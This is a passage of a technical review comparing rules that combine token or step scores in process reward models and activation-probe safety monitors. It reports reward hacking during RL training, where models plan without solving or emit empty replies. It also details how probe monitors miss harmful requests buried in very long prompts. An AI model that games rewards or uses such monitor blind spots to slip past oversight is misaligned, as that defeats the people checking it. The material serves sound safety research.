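Best-of-N selection generates N solutions to a problem and keeps the one with the highest sequence score. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used it to compare the last value, the product and the minimum as sequence scores. They report that the last value did significantly better than the other two for reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse for those trained on human or judge labels.

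Their detailed results support a weaker version of this claim. The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven benchmarks when choosing among eight solutions. The solutions come from a 7-billion-parameter model in the first three columns of results and from a 72-billion-parameter model in the last three.

| Reward model (labels) | Last, 7B | Product, 7B | Minimum, 7B | Last, 72B | Product, 72B | Minimum, 72B |
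|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd (Monte Carlo) | **65.4** | 64.3 | 64.9 | 69.3 | **69.5** | 69.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (Monte Carlo) | 64.1 | 64.2 | **64.5** | 68.0 | **68.1** | 68.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B (Monte Carlo) | 63.9 | **64.2** | 63.4 | 66.6 | **69.4** | 67.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B (Monte Carlo) | 63.1 | **64.9** | 63.5 | 67.5 | **69.3** | 67.8 |
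| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (human) | 64.7 | 64.9 | **65.6** | 68.6 | **69.4** | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (Monte Carlo and judge agree) | 66.1 | **67.6** | 67.1 | 69.5 | **69.9** | 69.7 |

The fairest comparison is between the first and fifth rows, because both reward models started from the same language model. On the 7B solutions, the last value beat the product by 1.1 points with Monte Carlo labels but trailed it by 0.2 with human labels. On the 72B solutions, the last value trailed by 0.2 points with Monte Carlo labels and 0.8 with human labels. The labels therefore shifted the results in the predicted direction on both sets, but changed which method scored higher only on the 7B solutions. For the other three models with Monte Carlo labels, the product beat the last value on both sets.

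One benchmark can account for most of the difference between two averages. For RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B on the 72B solutions, the product scored 83.4% on MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and the last value scored 67.1%. On the other six benchmarks, the product averaged 67.0% and the last value averaged 66.5%.

Even a small difference can change a conclusion. Choosing the most common answer among the eight 7B solutions, without a reward model, gives 66.2%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beats this with the product (67.6%) but not with the last value (66.1%). Using only the last value would make this reward model look no better than a majority vote.

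The rules often agree partly because the lowest score is frequently the last one. For four of the reward models that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues examined, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, this was true of more than 40% of solutions. In those solutions, a developer who uses the minimum to check every step is in effect checking the final answer. The researchers see this as a sign that the models have shifted from judging steps to judging outcomes.

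Best-of-N tests encourage that drift because they count a solution as correct whenever its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is flawed. A reward model trained on 860,000 solutions with Monte Carlo labels scored 65.9% in best-of-8 selection, while the one trained on human labels scored 64.9%. But on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, the Monte Carlo model had an F1 score of 40.1, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on human labels. Likewise, the best aggregation rule for picking right answers may not be the best for rejecting bad reasoning.

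### When the rule matters little

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model without human labels or known answers, using a language model's judgments of where each solution first goes wrong. Each step score is defined as the probability that the step is correct. In best-of-8 selection, using only the last step's score worked just as well as multiplying the step scores, although multiplication should suit scores defined this way. The table gives average accuracy in percent over three mathematics benchmarks.

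| Model that wrote the solutions | Last value | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.1 | 42.1 |

The two rules differ by at most one point, and the reported spread between runs reached 1.8 points on individual benchmarks, so the results give no clear reason to prefer either rule.

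The reward model's prompt may explain this, because it instructs the model to mark every step after the first error as incorrect too. If the model follows this instruction, each step score is closer to the probability that no error has occurred so far. The last score then covers the whole solution, as it does with Monte Carlo labels, and multiplying the scores counts the probability of an early error more than once. Choosing a rule for combining scores therefore requires knowing both how a paper defines a step score and how the reward model treats steps after an error.

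### When the maximum fails

Taking the highest score suits a monitor that looks for one dangerous token, but it can mislead when scoring solutions, because a solution with one excellent step can still be wrong. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, tested this rule alongside three others. Their model scores each step twice, once after reading the earlier steps and once after reading the later steps in reverse order, and combines the two scores using learned weights.

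In one published example, a solution goes wrong at the second of five steps. The model scores the steps 1.00, 0.31, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.17. The mean is 0.37, the last value 0.17, the minimum 0.01 and the product 0.0002, but the maximum is 1.00 because the first step is correct. A version of the model that reads only from left to right scores the same steps 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, and no aggregation rule can recover an error that the step scores miss.

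Across 54 combinations of reward model, training objective, benchmark and source of solutions, best-of-N accuracy averaged 47.45% with the mean, 47.34% with the minimum, 47.01% with the product and 45.88% with the maximum. The mean did well even though it dilutes errors, because the solutions printed in the paper have only five steps each and scores tend to stay low after an error, leaving few high scores to dilute it. The study did not test using only the last step's score, which would have been informative because the training labels came from Monte Carlo estimation.

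The maximum performs poorly on average, but its accuracy differs greatly between training objectives. Each objective covers 18 of the 54 combinations, and the following accuracies, in percent, are averages of the published results for each objective.

| Training objective | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Classify each step as right or wrong | 46.7 | 43.4 |
| Predict each step's label with squared error | 47.7 | 46.6 |
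| Rank steps against each other | 47.6 | 47.6 |

With the classification objective, any correct step should score near 1, so the maximum can barely distinguish a good solution from one that only starts well. The ranking objective also trains the model to score later correct steps above earlier ones. The highest score then probably reflects how far the correct reasoning goes, which would explain why the maximum performs about as well as the minimum with this objective.

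### Learning step scores from final answers

The aggregation rule can also determine what the step scores mean, if developers use it while training the reward model. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that finds errors in individual steps, but they had labels only for final answers. For each step, their model estimates the probability that the solution up to that point contains an error. An aggregation rule combines these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution, and training compares that prediction with the label.

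In a preliminary experiment, training a process reward model with the maximum error probability across steps as the solution's score turned it into an outcome reward model. This rule, equivalent to taking the minimum probability of being correct, is the obvious choice because one error makes a solution wrong. But the model soon produced meaningful scores only at the last step and the same uninformative value everywhere else. The last score is computed after the entire solution, so it is enough to predict the label, and training with the maximum does not require the earlier scores to be informative.

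Jia and colleagues replaced the maximum with a softmax-weighted average, which gives every step some weight. If one of ten steps has an error probability of 1 and the others have 0, the maximum is 1 and the mean is 0.1. The softmax-weighted average is 0.94 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.23 at a temperature of 1. The main experiments used a temperature of 1, so despite the paper's title, the rule was closer to the mean than to the weakest link.

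The resulting model had an average F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench with a 7-billion-parameter base, against 38.1 for the best competing method. With a 3-billion-parameter base, the scores were 37.6 and 30.9. Raising the temperature worsened results on easy problems, where few steps contain errors, and improved them on hard ones. In a separate experiment with a different base model and solution labels derived from human step labels, a temperature of 0.2 worked best and did nearly as well as training on the step labels themselves. The best compromise between the mean and the maximum therefore depends on the data and the model.

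### Summed step rewards in reinforcement learning

In the best-of-N tests above, the solutions already exist, so a biased aggregation rule can only lead to a bad choice among them. Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the solutions, so the model can learn to produce whatever the rule scores highly. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much more the rule can matter in this setting.

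Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with its own reward plus all later rewards, often with a discount for distant ones. Without a discount, the credit for step $t$ of an $n$-step solution is

$$G_t^{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i=t}^{n}r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for step $i$. This sum has no fixed upper limit. If every step earns 0.5, a 5-step solution earns 2.5 and a 20-step solution earns 10, so the model can gain by adding steps that the reward model likes.

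Cheng and colleagues use the lowest reward instead. If $w$ is the step with the lowest reward, then

$$G_t^{\min}=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w.\end{cases}$$

Each step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's reward, and later steps get no credit. Adding good steps cannot raise the credit above the lowest reward. In practice, the method multiplies each reward $r_i$ by a weight $e^{-r_i/\phi}/\sum_j e^{-r_j/\phi}$ and sums the results. This gives a softmax-weighted average that counts low rewards more and approaches the minimum as the temperature $\phi$ nears zero.

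The paper illustrates the difference with a wrong nine-step solution from training. Steps 1 to 3 plan the solution and steps 4 to 9 carry it out, with errors in steps 5, 7, 8 and 9. The illustration uses a temperature of 1 and leaves out the baseline that training normally subtracts.

| Step | Reward | Credit with the sum | Credit with the softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | -0.14 |
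| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | -0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | -0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | -0.17 | -0.27 |
| 5 (error) | -0.53 | -1.07 | -0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | -0.54 | -0.21 |
| 7 (error) | -0.70 | -1.24 | -0.25 |
| 8 (error) | -0.22 | -0.54 | -0.08 |
| 9 (error) | -0.32 | -0.32 | -0.05 |

With the sum, training makes the planning steps more probable and the solving steps less probable, even though the whole solution is wrong. The model can therefore get a higher reward by planning and never solving, which Cheng and colleagues observed. In one of their examples, the trained model responds to a trigonometry problem with seven steps of advice, such as combining the constant terms, and never calculates anything. The softened minimum makes every step less probable, most of all the first error.

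The main experiments trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a temperature of 0.1 and a reward model based on human correctness labels. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed rewards collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, below the model's 39.5% before training. Training with the minimum reward instead of the sum stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

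The table gives the best results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the minimum, next to those for rewards based only on checking the final answer. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Reward | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME24 | AMC23 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.8 | 29.8 | 35.1 | 13.3 | 47.5 | 39.5 |
| Final answer only | 79.4 | 36.8 | 41.8 | 23.3 | 60.0 | 48.3 |
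| Step rewards only | 81.8 | 38.2 | 44.7 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 48.3 |
| Step rewards, plus answer checks on a tenth of problems | 82.6 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 20.0 | 82.5 | 53.3 |

The paper reports an average of 49.3% for step rewards alone, but the method's five benchmark scores average 48.3%, the same as for checking answers. Step rewards still needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Almost all of the combined method's five-point lead comes from AMC23. The paper also reports the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to inflate the results.

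The minimum stopped the model from planning without solving, but it did not end reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing the task. With step rewards alone, the model began writing irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." or nothing at all at training step 270. Another failure occurred when the researchers subtracted a baseline, the average step reward of the other responses, at every step. Responses with more steps lost more, so the model learned to write its whole solution as one long step without blank lines.

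The comparison shows that the sum was harmful, but not that the minimum is the best alternative. Cheng and colleagues did not test a mean, which would also keep the credit from growing with the number of steps. Their temperature experiment suggests that the exact minimum is not essential. A temperature of 0.01 gives nearly the exact minimum, and higher temperatures give softer versions of it. On Qwen2.5-7B, with some answer checks included, average accuracy was 42.8% at 0.01, 45.6% at 0.1 and 42.8% at 1.

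Stability also depends on the reward model. Gadetsky and colleagues used the same code and the same minimum-based credit to compare their unsupervised reward model with one trained on human labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 training steps with the human-labelled reward model, but finished training with the unsupervised one and showed no sign of reward hacking. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed with both, after about 30 steps with the human-labelled model and about 100 with the unsupervised one. The early collapse with human labels is hard to compare directly with the 270 steps in *Stop Summation*, because Gadetsky and colleagues used twice the learning rate.

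### Length bias in a single score

An outcome reward model gives each response a single score, so it has no scores to combine, but it can still learn a length bias from its training data. Developers often train such a model on pairs of responses, using the same loss as direct preference optimization (DPO) but with the difference between the two reward scores as the margin. If judges prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs, as in the earlier DPO example, a model that can use only length learns to score the longer response about 0.4 higher.

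In real preference data, preferred responses can be longer than rejected ones, as they were, slightly, in Park and colleagues' data. From such pairs alone, a reward model cannot separate a preference for length from a preference for the content that came with it. Developers can correct the reward for length afterwards, but changing the aggregation rule would have no effect because the model gives each response only one score.

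The empty and one-line responses in *Stop Summation* show that the bias can also favour short text. The reward model's score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows it, so "Thank you." can get a high score as a harmless opening. That response has only one step, so the sum, product, mean, minimum and last value of its step scores are all the same number.

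## Combining probe outputs in activation monitors

A safety monitor has to apply the same threshold to a short question and to a prompt containing an entire codebase, which can be thousands of times longer. The aggregation rule can therefore matter far more in monitoring than in choosing among eight solutions to one problem.

### From activations to a flag

A monitor takes each token's activations from one or more of the model's layers, often near the middle. A probe turns each token's activations into a score, and an aggregation rule combines these into one score for the text. If that score exceeds a set threshold, the monitor flags the text, and may block the request or pass it to a slower, more accurate classifier. The probe needs very little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway.

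Developers usually know only whether a whole text is harmful, so they combine the probe's token scores into one score and train the probe to make that score match the text's label, as Jia and colleagues trained their reward model on final answers. Averaging the scores gives each token in a 250-token text a 1/250 weight in each training update, whereas taking the maximum lets only the highest-scoring token affect the update.

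Suppose a harmful passage of 200 tokens scores +5 per token and all other tokens score -2. In a 250-token prompt, the mean is

$$\frac{200\times 5-50\times 2}{250}=3.6.$$

In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the mean is about -2.0. With a threshold of 0, the monitor flags the short prompt and misses the long one, although both contain the same harmful passage. The table compares the mean with other rules and includes a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens in which a single token, perhaps the name of a hacking tool, scores +5 and the rest score -2. The moving average at token $t$ is half the token's own score plus half the previous moving average.

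| Rule | Harmful, 250 tokens | Harmful, 900,000 tokens | Harmless, 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.6 | -2.0 | -2.0 |
| Softmax-weighted average, temperature 1 | 5.0 | -0.6 | -2.0 |
| Highest average over 10 tokens | 5.0 | 5.0 | -1.3 |
| Highest moving average | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Maximum | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Only the 10-token window gives the right answer for all three prompts. The example favors this method because the harmful passage is long and the misleading one is a single token. A three-word harmful request would not fill the window, and ten technical terms in a row could cause a false alarm.

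### Long prompts in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on their probes for detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 prompts, none of them long, because the activations for a full set of long prompts do not fit in the training hardware's memory. They tested the probes on short and very long prompts. They made harmless long prompts by adding software repositories before or after coding questions from real users, which brought the average length to more than 900,000 tokens. They made long attacks by placing a harmful request at the start or end of such a text, or just before the last repository.

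Each probe's threshold was chosen on short prompts to minimize a weighted error. In this error, flagging one percentage point more of the ordinary harmless prompts counted as much as missing ten percentage points more of the attacks. The table lists the resulting error rates in percent.

| Rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged |
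|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear probe) | 99.13 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 1.05 |
| Highest moving average (linear probe) | 1.73 | 13.55 | 11.37 | 1.01 |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.88 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 0.3 |
| Maximum (probe trained with attention weights) | 0.0 | 43.97 | 8.35 | 1.88 |
| Maximum (probe trained with the maximum) | 0.4 | 7.76 | 15.31 | 0.3 |
| Highest attention-weighted window of 10 tokens (selected probe) | 3.03 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 0.7 |

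On short prompts, the rules perform broadly similarly, missing 8% to 15% of attacks and flagging less than 2% of ordinary harmless prompts. A developer who tested only on short prompts would not see that one of these probes misses nearly every long attack and another flags almost half of long harmless prompts.

The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of the combining rule, because the moving-average probe is trained as a mean probe and differs only in scoring. That change cuts the share of long attacks missed from 99.13% to 1.73% but raises the false alarm rate on long prompts from 0.5% to 13.55%. The moving average puts about 94% of its weight on the latest four tokens, so it behaves much like a maximum.

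The maximum-based probes have several heads, each with its own learned weights, and add together the highest token score from each head. Each maximum tends to rise with sequence length, so more heads may make the problem worse. A version with 20 heads, trained and scored with the maximum, flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts.

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe missed 87.88% of the long attacks and flagged none of the 812 long harmless prompts, although they describe it as prone to false alarms on long prompts. Attention weights can in principle concentrate on a harmful passage of any length. But weights that are small enough to ignore across 50 ordinary tokens can together outweigh those on the harmful passage when there are 900,000 ordinary tokens.

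The attention rule can handle long prompts if the training data include them. A probe trained this way missed 1.34% of the long attacks and flagged 1.17% of the long harmless prompts, but the training cost 22 times as much. The main argument for the windowed probe is that it came close to this result without any long training prompts.

Small differences between the best probes mean little. The published percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, which would mean the selected probe missed seven and the moving average missed four. The overall ranking also depends on the weights given to the two errors. The paper's combined test error again gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. On that measure, the mean linear probe has a lower error than the moving average (6.18% versus 8.63%), even though it misses almost every long attack.

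### Which errors a new threshold could repair

A threshold chosen on short prompts may be too high or too low for long ones. If harmful long prompts still score above harmless long ones, a separate threshold for long prompts can correct most of the errors. If the scores overlap, moving the threshold can reduce missed attacks only by increasing false alarms, or vice versa.

Kramár and colleagues published a second set of results that helps distinguish these cases. It weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic 50 times as heavily as a missed attack, instead of ten times, which favours higher thresholds. Each cell gives the error rate in percent under the original weighting, then under the 50-fold weighting.

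| Rule | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear probe) | 99.13 → 100 | 0.5 → 0.0 |
| Highest moving average (linear probe) | 1.73 → 4.76 | 13.55 → 4.19 |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.88 → 92.21 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Maximum (trained with attention weights) | 0.0 → 2.16 | 43.97 → 3.82 |
| Maximum (trained with the maximum) | 0.4 → 3.90 | 7.76 → 3.33 |
| Highest attention-weighted window (selected probe) | 3.03 → 9.96 | 1.23 → 0.37 |

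A stricter threshold appears to prevent most of the false alarms that come from taking the maximum score. For the probe trained with attention weights, it cut the false alarm rate from 43.97% to 3.82%, while the rate of missed long attacks rose by only about two percentage points. The stricter threshold also applied to short prompts, where the rate of missed attacks rose from 8.35% to 24.13%. Using it only for long prompts would avoid that increase. The moving average shows the same pattern with smaller changes.

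These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the threshold, because a new weighting could also select a different training run. The researchers trained each kind of probe 100 times with different random starting values and kept the run with the lowest validation error. The selected run changed for a 20-head probe trained on windows and scored with the maximum. Its false alarm rate on long prompts rose from 6.53% to 19.33% with the stricter weighting, and a higher threshold alone cannot increase false alarms.

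The mean probe needs a lower threshold, and the paper reports no results for one. The invented example suggests that lowering the threshold would help little, because the harmful passage raises the mean of a 900,000-token prompt by only $7\times 200/900{,}000$, or about 0.0016. If the other token scores were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the mean would still vary by about 0.0011 between harmless prompts. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts would then catch about 20% of the attacks. Real codebases also differ in their average scores. If those averages had a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold with the same false-positive rate would catch about 1% of the attacks, no better than flagging prompts at random.

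The published errors are consistent with such an overlap. At its original threshold, the mean probe flagged four of the 812 long harmless prompts (0.5%) and two of the 231 long attacks (0.9%). Adjusting the threshold may help the attention probe more. It raised no false alarms on long prompts, so its threshold could be lowered somewhat without causing any, but it is unknown how many of the missed attacks this would catch.

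Detection on very short texts has a similar limit. In a simulation of AI-text detection, *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) finds that a threshold set for 10-token texts cuts false positives from 29.5% to 1%, but also cuts detection from 52.5% to 4.3%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) distinguishes this problem from a shortage of data. More harmless examples can make a threshold more reliable, but they cannot guarantee that a threshold exists that separates the two kinds of text.

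### Shorter texts and evenly spread evidence

The rules that missed most of the long attacks in the Gemini study were among the best in an earlier study of shorter texts. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B to find high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice or reports of danger at a building site. Attention weighting, softmax weighting and the mean did best on their six test sets, with small differences among the three, and using just the last token did worst.

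Their explanation is that these three rules use every token, and whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole situation. The maximum and the 40-token window performed nearly as well only on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may be enough to decide the label.

The study also avoids the threshold problem because it compares rules mainly by AUROC, which needs no threshold. A rule whose scores drift with length can still have a high AUROC if the harmful and harmless texts are about equally long. The two studies are therefore compatible. McKenzie and colleagues show which rules rank short texts well, while the Gemini results also show what happens when a threshold set on short texts is applied to long ones.

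Kramár and colleagues found much the same when the test data resembled the training data. They tested their probes on 12 public classification datasets, using activations from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The attention probe was among the best. Its median AUROC in their detailed results was 0.983, compared with 0.979 for the windowed probe they had selected for long prompts.

The best rule can also differ between behaviours within the same model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared three rules on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For high-stakes conversations, a mean probe had an AUROC of 0.774, an attention probe 0.755 and the last-token probes about 0.69. For sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's false claim, the best last-token probe reached 0.879 and the two mean probes came last.

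The sycophancy data explain the reversal. In one training example, a professor says that Bishkek is in Germany. The sycophantic reply is "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany", and the honest one ends with "Kyrgyzstan". Almost all the evidence is in the final word, so averaging dilutes it even though the replies have only about a dozen tokens. The attention probe stayed competitive because it learned to give more weight to the informative tokens. In one example, it put 38% of its weight on the word that repeated the user's claim.

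An attention probe does not always learn to weight the right tokens. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that attention probes were consistently worse than mean probes at detecting harmful completions. In one test, the gap was largest for long completions, and giving harmful and harmless examples equal weight in training reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. An attention probe has to learn how to score tokens and which ones matter, and a dataset with few harmful examples provides little evidence about which ones matter.

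A probe that reads only the last token can miss evidence that appears earlier, even in a single statement. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes to tell whether a statement is true. Probes trained on all of a statement's tokens beat the same kind of classifier trained on the last token alone in all but two combinations of model and dataset, where the methods were about equal.

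### Requiring several windows to agree

A windowed maximum reduces the effect of single-token spikes, but a harmless text about a dangerous subject can contain whole passages that score highly. A biology student's question may use many of the same terms as a request for help with a weapon. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, try to prevent such false alarms by requiring several windows to support the decision.

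Their method first averages the token scores $z_t$ over windows of 16 tokens. During training, it then takes the $K$ windows with the highest averages and averages those:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k},\qquad z_{\text{text}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}_K}\bar z_t,$$

where $\mathcal{T}_K$ contains the end positions of those windows. For a text to score highly, the average of all $K$ windows has to be high. The main experiments use $K=8$, which did better than 4 or 16. With too many windows, weak evidence starts to dilute the strong evidence, as in a mean.

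The method also penalizes variation among the window averages, but only on harmless training texts. The penalty gives high averages more weight, so that the probe learns not to produce isolated peaks. The researchers do not apply the full penalty to harmful texts, because these can have several separate harmful passages and because performance usually fell when they tried it.

The main comparison is with SWiM, an earlier method that uses the same 16-token windows but weights them by a softmax during training. On biology conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%, but the share of harmful conversations caught at a 1% false positive rate rose by what appears to be 35.55 percentage points. The paper calls this gain a percentage, but another gain it reports the same way, 16.80%, is the difference between scores of 82.15 and 65.35.

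AUROC changes little despite the large gain because it covers all false positive rates, while a monitor operates only at the lowest ones. He et al. therefore also report a log-space AUROC, which averages the detection rate over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. A random score would get about 2%. Most of the gain in biology came from the windowing rule, which raised this measure from 65.35% to 78.83%. Adding the penalty on variation raised it to 82.15%.

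The next table compares the rules on two other tasks, using averages of the published log-space AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. The high-stakes test sets come from McKenzie et al. According to He et al., the conversations about chemical and biological weapons average about 3,000 tokens and the high-stakes texts about 300.

| Rule used in training | Chemical weapons (%) | High-stakes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 55.7 | 67.1 |
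| Softmax-weighted average | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Attention-weighted average | 75.1 | 69.7 |
| Highest attention-weighted window | 70.1 | 62.8 |
| SWiM | 78.9 | 65.9 |
| Average of the top 8 windows, with the penalty | 81.7 | 66.5 |

On the high-stakes texts, the three rules that use the whole text all beat the three that use windows. This is also true for the other two models in the study, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, so the ranking that McKenzie and colleagues found on a 70-billion-parameter model holds on these smaller models too. On chemical weapons, SWiM and the new method do best, and the mean does worst.

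Most of the harmful chemistry texts come from attempts to get past a model's safeguards, while many of the harmless ones are exam questions, which are probably much shorter. A rule whose scores rise with length would separate the two groups better because of that difference. Length may not be the only reason for the reversal, since the windowed maximum also uses a small neural network, while most of the other probes are linear.

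The choice of harmless texts strongly affects results in biology. The windowed maximum from the Gemini study had a log-space AUROC of 93.4% when the harmless texts were ordinary chats, but only 19.6% when both the harmful and the harmless texts were biology conversations. The top-8 method fell from 96.0% to 68.3%. A rule that works when harmless text is mostly computer code, as in the long Gemini prompts, may therefore fail for users who work in the monitored subject.

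Because the windows overlap, one extreme token can raise all of the top eight. The token falls within 16 consecutive windows, and if the text around it scores uniformly, those windows have equal averages, so the average of the top eight equals the highest one. For example, if one token scores +40 and the others -2, each of the 16 windows averages about 0.6, and so do the top eight. The formula therefore does not require high scores in eight separate passages. The gains may come instead from training, where the rule spreads each correction over more tokens than a softmax that concentrates on the best window.

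The 1% false positive rate comes from a threshold set on the harmless test texts themselves, whereas a deployed monitor needs a threshold before it runs on new texts. He and colleagues also still found false alarms in long expert conversations and in discussions of a computer game about spreading a disease, where many passages use the suspicious vocabulary.

### Training with one rule and scoring with another

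The monitor averages the top eight windows only during training. In deployment, it has to produce a score before the text ends, when the top windows aren't yet known, so it uses a moving average of the window averages that gives each new window a weight of 0.1. Many monitors similarly use different rules in training and in deployment, because the best rule for training may be too slow in use or may fail on long texts.

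Taking the maximum score over all tokens can hurt performance when the probe was trained on only one position in the text. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) computed probe directions from the activations at the last token of each text. They then scored new texts either at the last token or by the maximum over all tokens. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and using the maximum lowered AUROC in all six cases, by 0.051 to 0.101 for truthfulness and by 0.043 to 0.078 for sentiment.

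A direction that separates true from false answers at the last token can respond to something unrelated at earlier tokens. The maximum score then comes from the token where that unrelated response is strongest. Sadeghi and Becker therefore limit their conclusion to the mismatch between fitting a direction at the last token and taking the maximum over all tokens. They did not fit a direction on all token positions, so the result does not show that the maximum is a bad rule for probes trained to use it.

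They also tested the mean, this time fitting a new direction on averaged activations so that training and scoring matched. The mean was worse than the last token by 0.007 to 0.016 for truthfulness and better by 0.006 to 0.015 for sentiment, though none of the sentiment gains were statistically significant. Sentiment is spread over a whole review, which may be why averaging does no harm there.

The Gemini results are less consistent. When scored with the maximum, the probe trained with attention weights flagged 43.97% of the long harmless prompts, and the one trained with the maximum flagged 7.76%. This comparison favours using the same rule for training and scoring, but the 20-head probe that flagged 82.14% also used the maximum for both. Results for these probes varied widely between training runs, so a single comparison is weak evidence.

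Training a probe on windows and then scoring with the maximum did little damage on long prompts. This mismatched probe missed 1.73% of the attacks and flagged 1.85% of the harmless prompts, while the matched version missed 3.03% and flagged 1.23%. On the 12 public datasets, the same switch lowered the median AUROC from 0.979 to 0.976 with 10 heads and from 0.978 to 0.970 with 20. A probe trained on windows has at least learned from tokens throughout the text, unlike a direction fitted only at the last token.

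Matching the two rules is therefore a sensible default. A mismatched pair needs its own test, because a probe's good result under its training rule is weak evidence of how it will perform under another. The mean linear probe and its moving-average version had similar errors on short prompts, which did not predict the large gap between them on long ones.

### How much the choice of tokens matters for deception probes

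In some settings, the choice of tokens hardly affects the result. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to detect deception by Gemma 2 9B. Each training example paired a factual statement with an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and the probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. The researchers varied the wording of the instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens used, and measured how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained. They repeated the experiment on a larger model.

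| Choice | Gemma 2 9B (%) | Llama 3.3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Layer | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Set of facts | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Tokens used | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If the AUROCs of the probes had a standard deviation of 0.10, 0.6% would mean that the choice of tokens accounts for a standard deviation of about 0.008. The wording of the instructions would account for about 0.084. A developer with limited time would therefore gain much more from rewriting the instructions than from choosing different tokens.

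The result provides limited evidence about aggregation rules because the experiment varied which tokens were scored and did not compare the mean with the maximum. The options were to score the first five tokens, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, or only the formatting tokens around the response. AUROC also does not reflect the choice of threshold, which caused much of the trouble with long prompts in the Gemini study.

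A factor's share of variance also depends on how widely the researchers vary it. Their 57 pairs of instructions included some controls that describe behaviour other than deception, which could be expected to produce poor deception probes. These controls increase the variance due to wording and so reduce every other factor's share. Aggregation could have explained much more of the variance if the texts had ranged from 100 to 900,000 tokens and the aggregation rules had included the mean and the maximum.

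Still, a better aggregation rule may be unable to fix the wording effect. On one set of questions that pressured the model to lie about facts it knew, a probe trained with the standard instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than chance. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. The researchers found those instructions by looking at the test results, so 0.697 is closer to an upper limit for their set of probes than to what a developer could expect in advance.

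## How to audit a sequence score

The aggregation rule largely determined which Gemini probes caught long attacks, but the deception probes hardly changed with the choice of tokens. Researchers can rarely tell in advance whether such choices will matter. Seven checks, done in order, can show whether a conclusion depends on the rule or on length. Most of them require only the token scores, lengths and labels.

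An invented dataset will show how the checks work. A developer asks a model 12 factual questions and wants to send the doubtful answers to a person. The developer reports that the summed log-probability of an answer predicts whether it is right, with an AUROC of 0.67.

| Answer (invented) | Tokens | Label | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Right | -3.0 | -0.30 | -0.9 |
| 2 | 10 | Right | -3.7 | -0.37 | -1.2 |
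| 3 | 10 | Right | -4.4 | -0.44 | -1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | Right | -5.0 | -0.50 | -2.6 |
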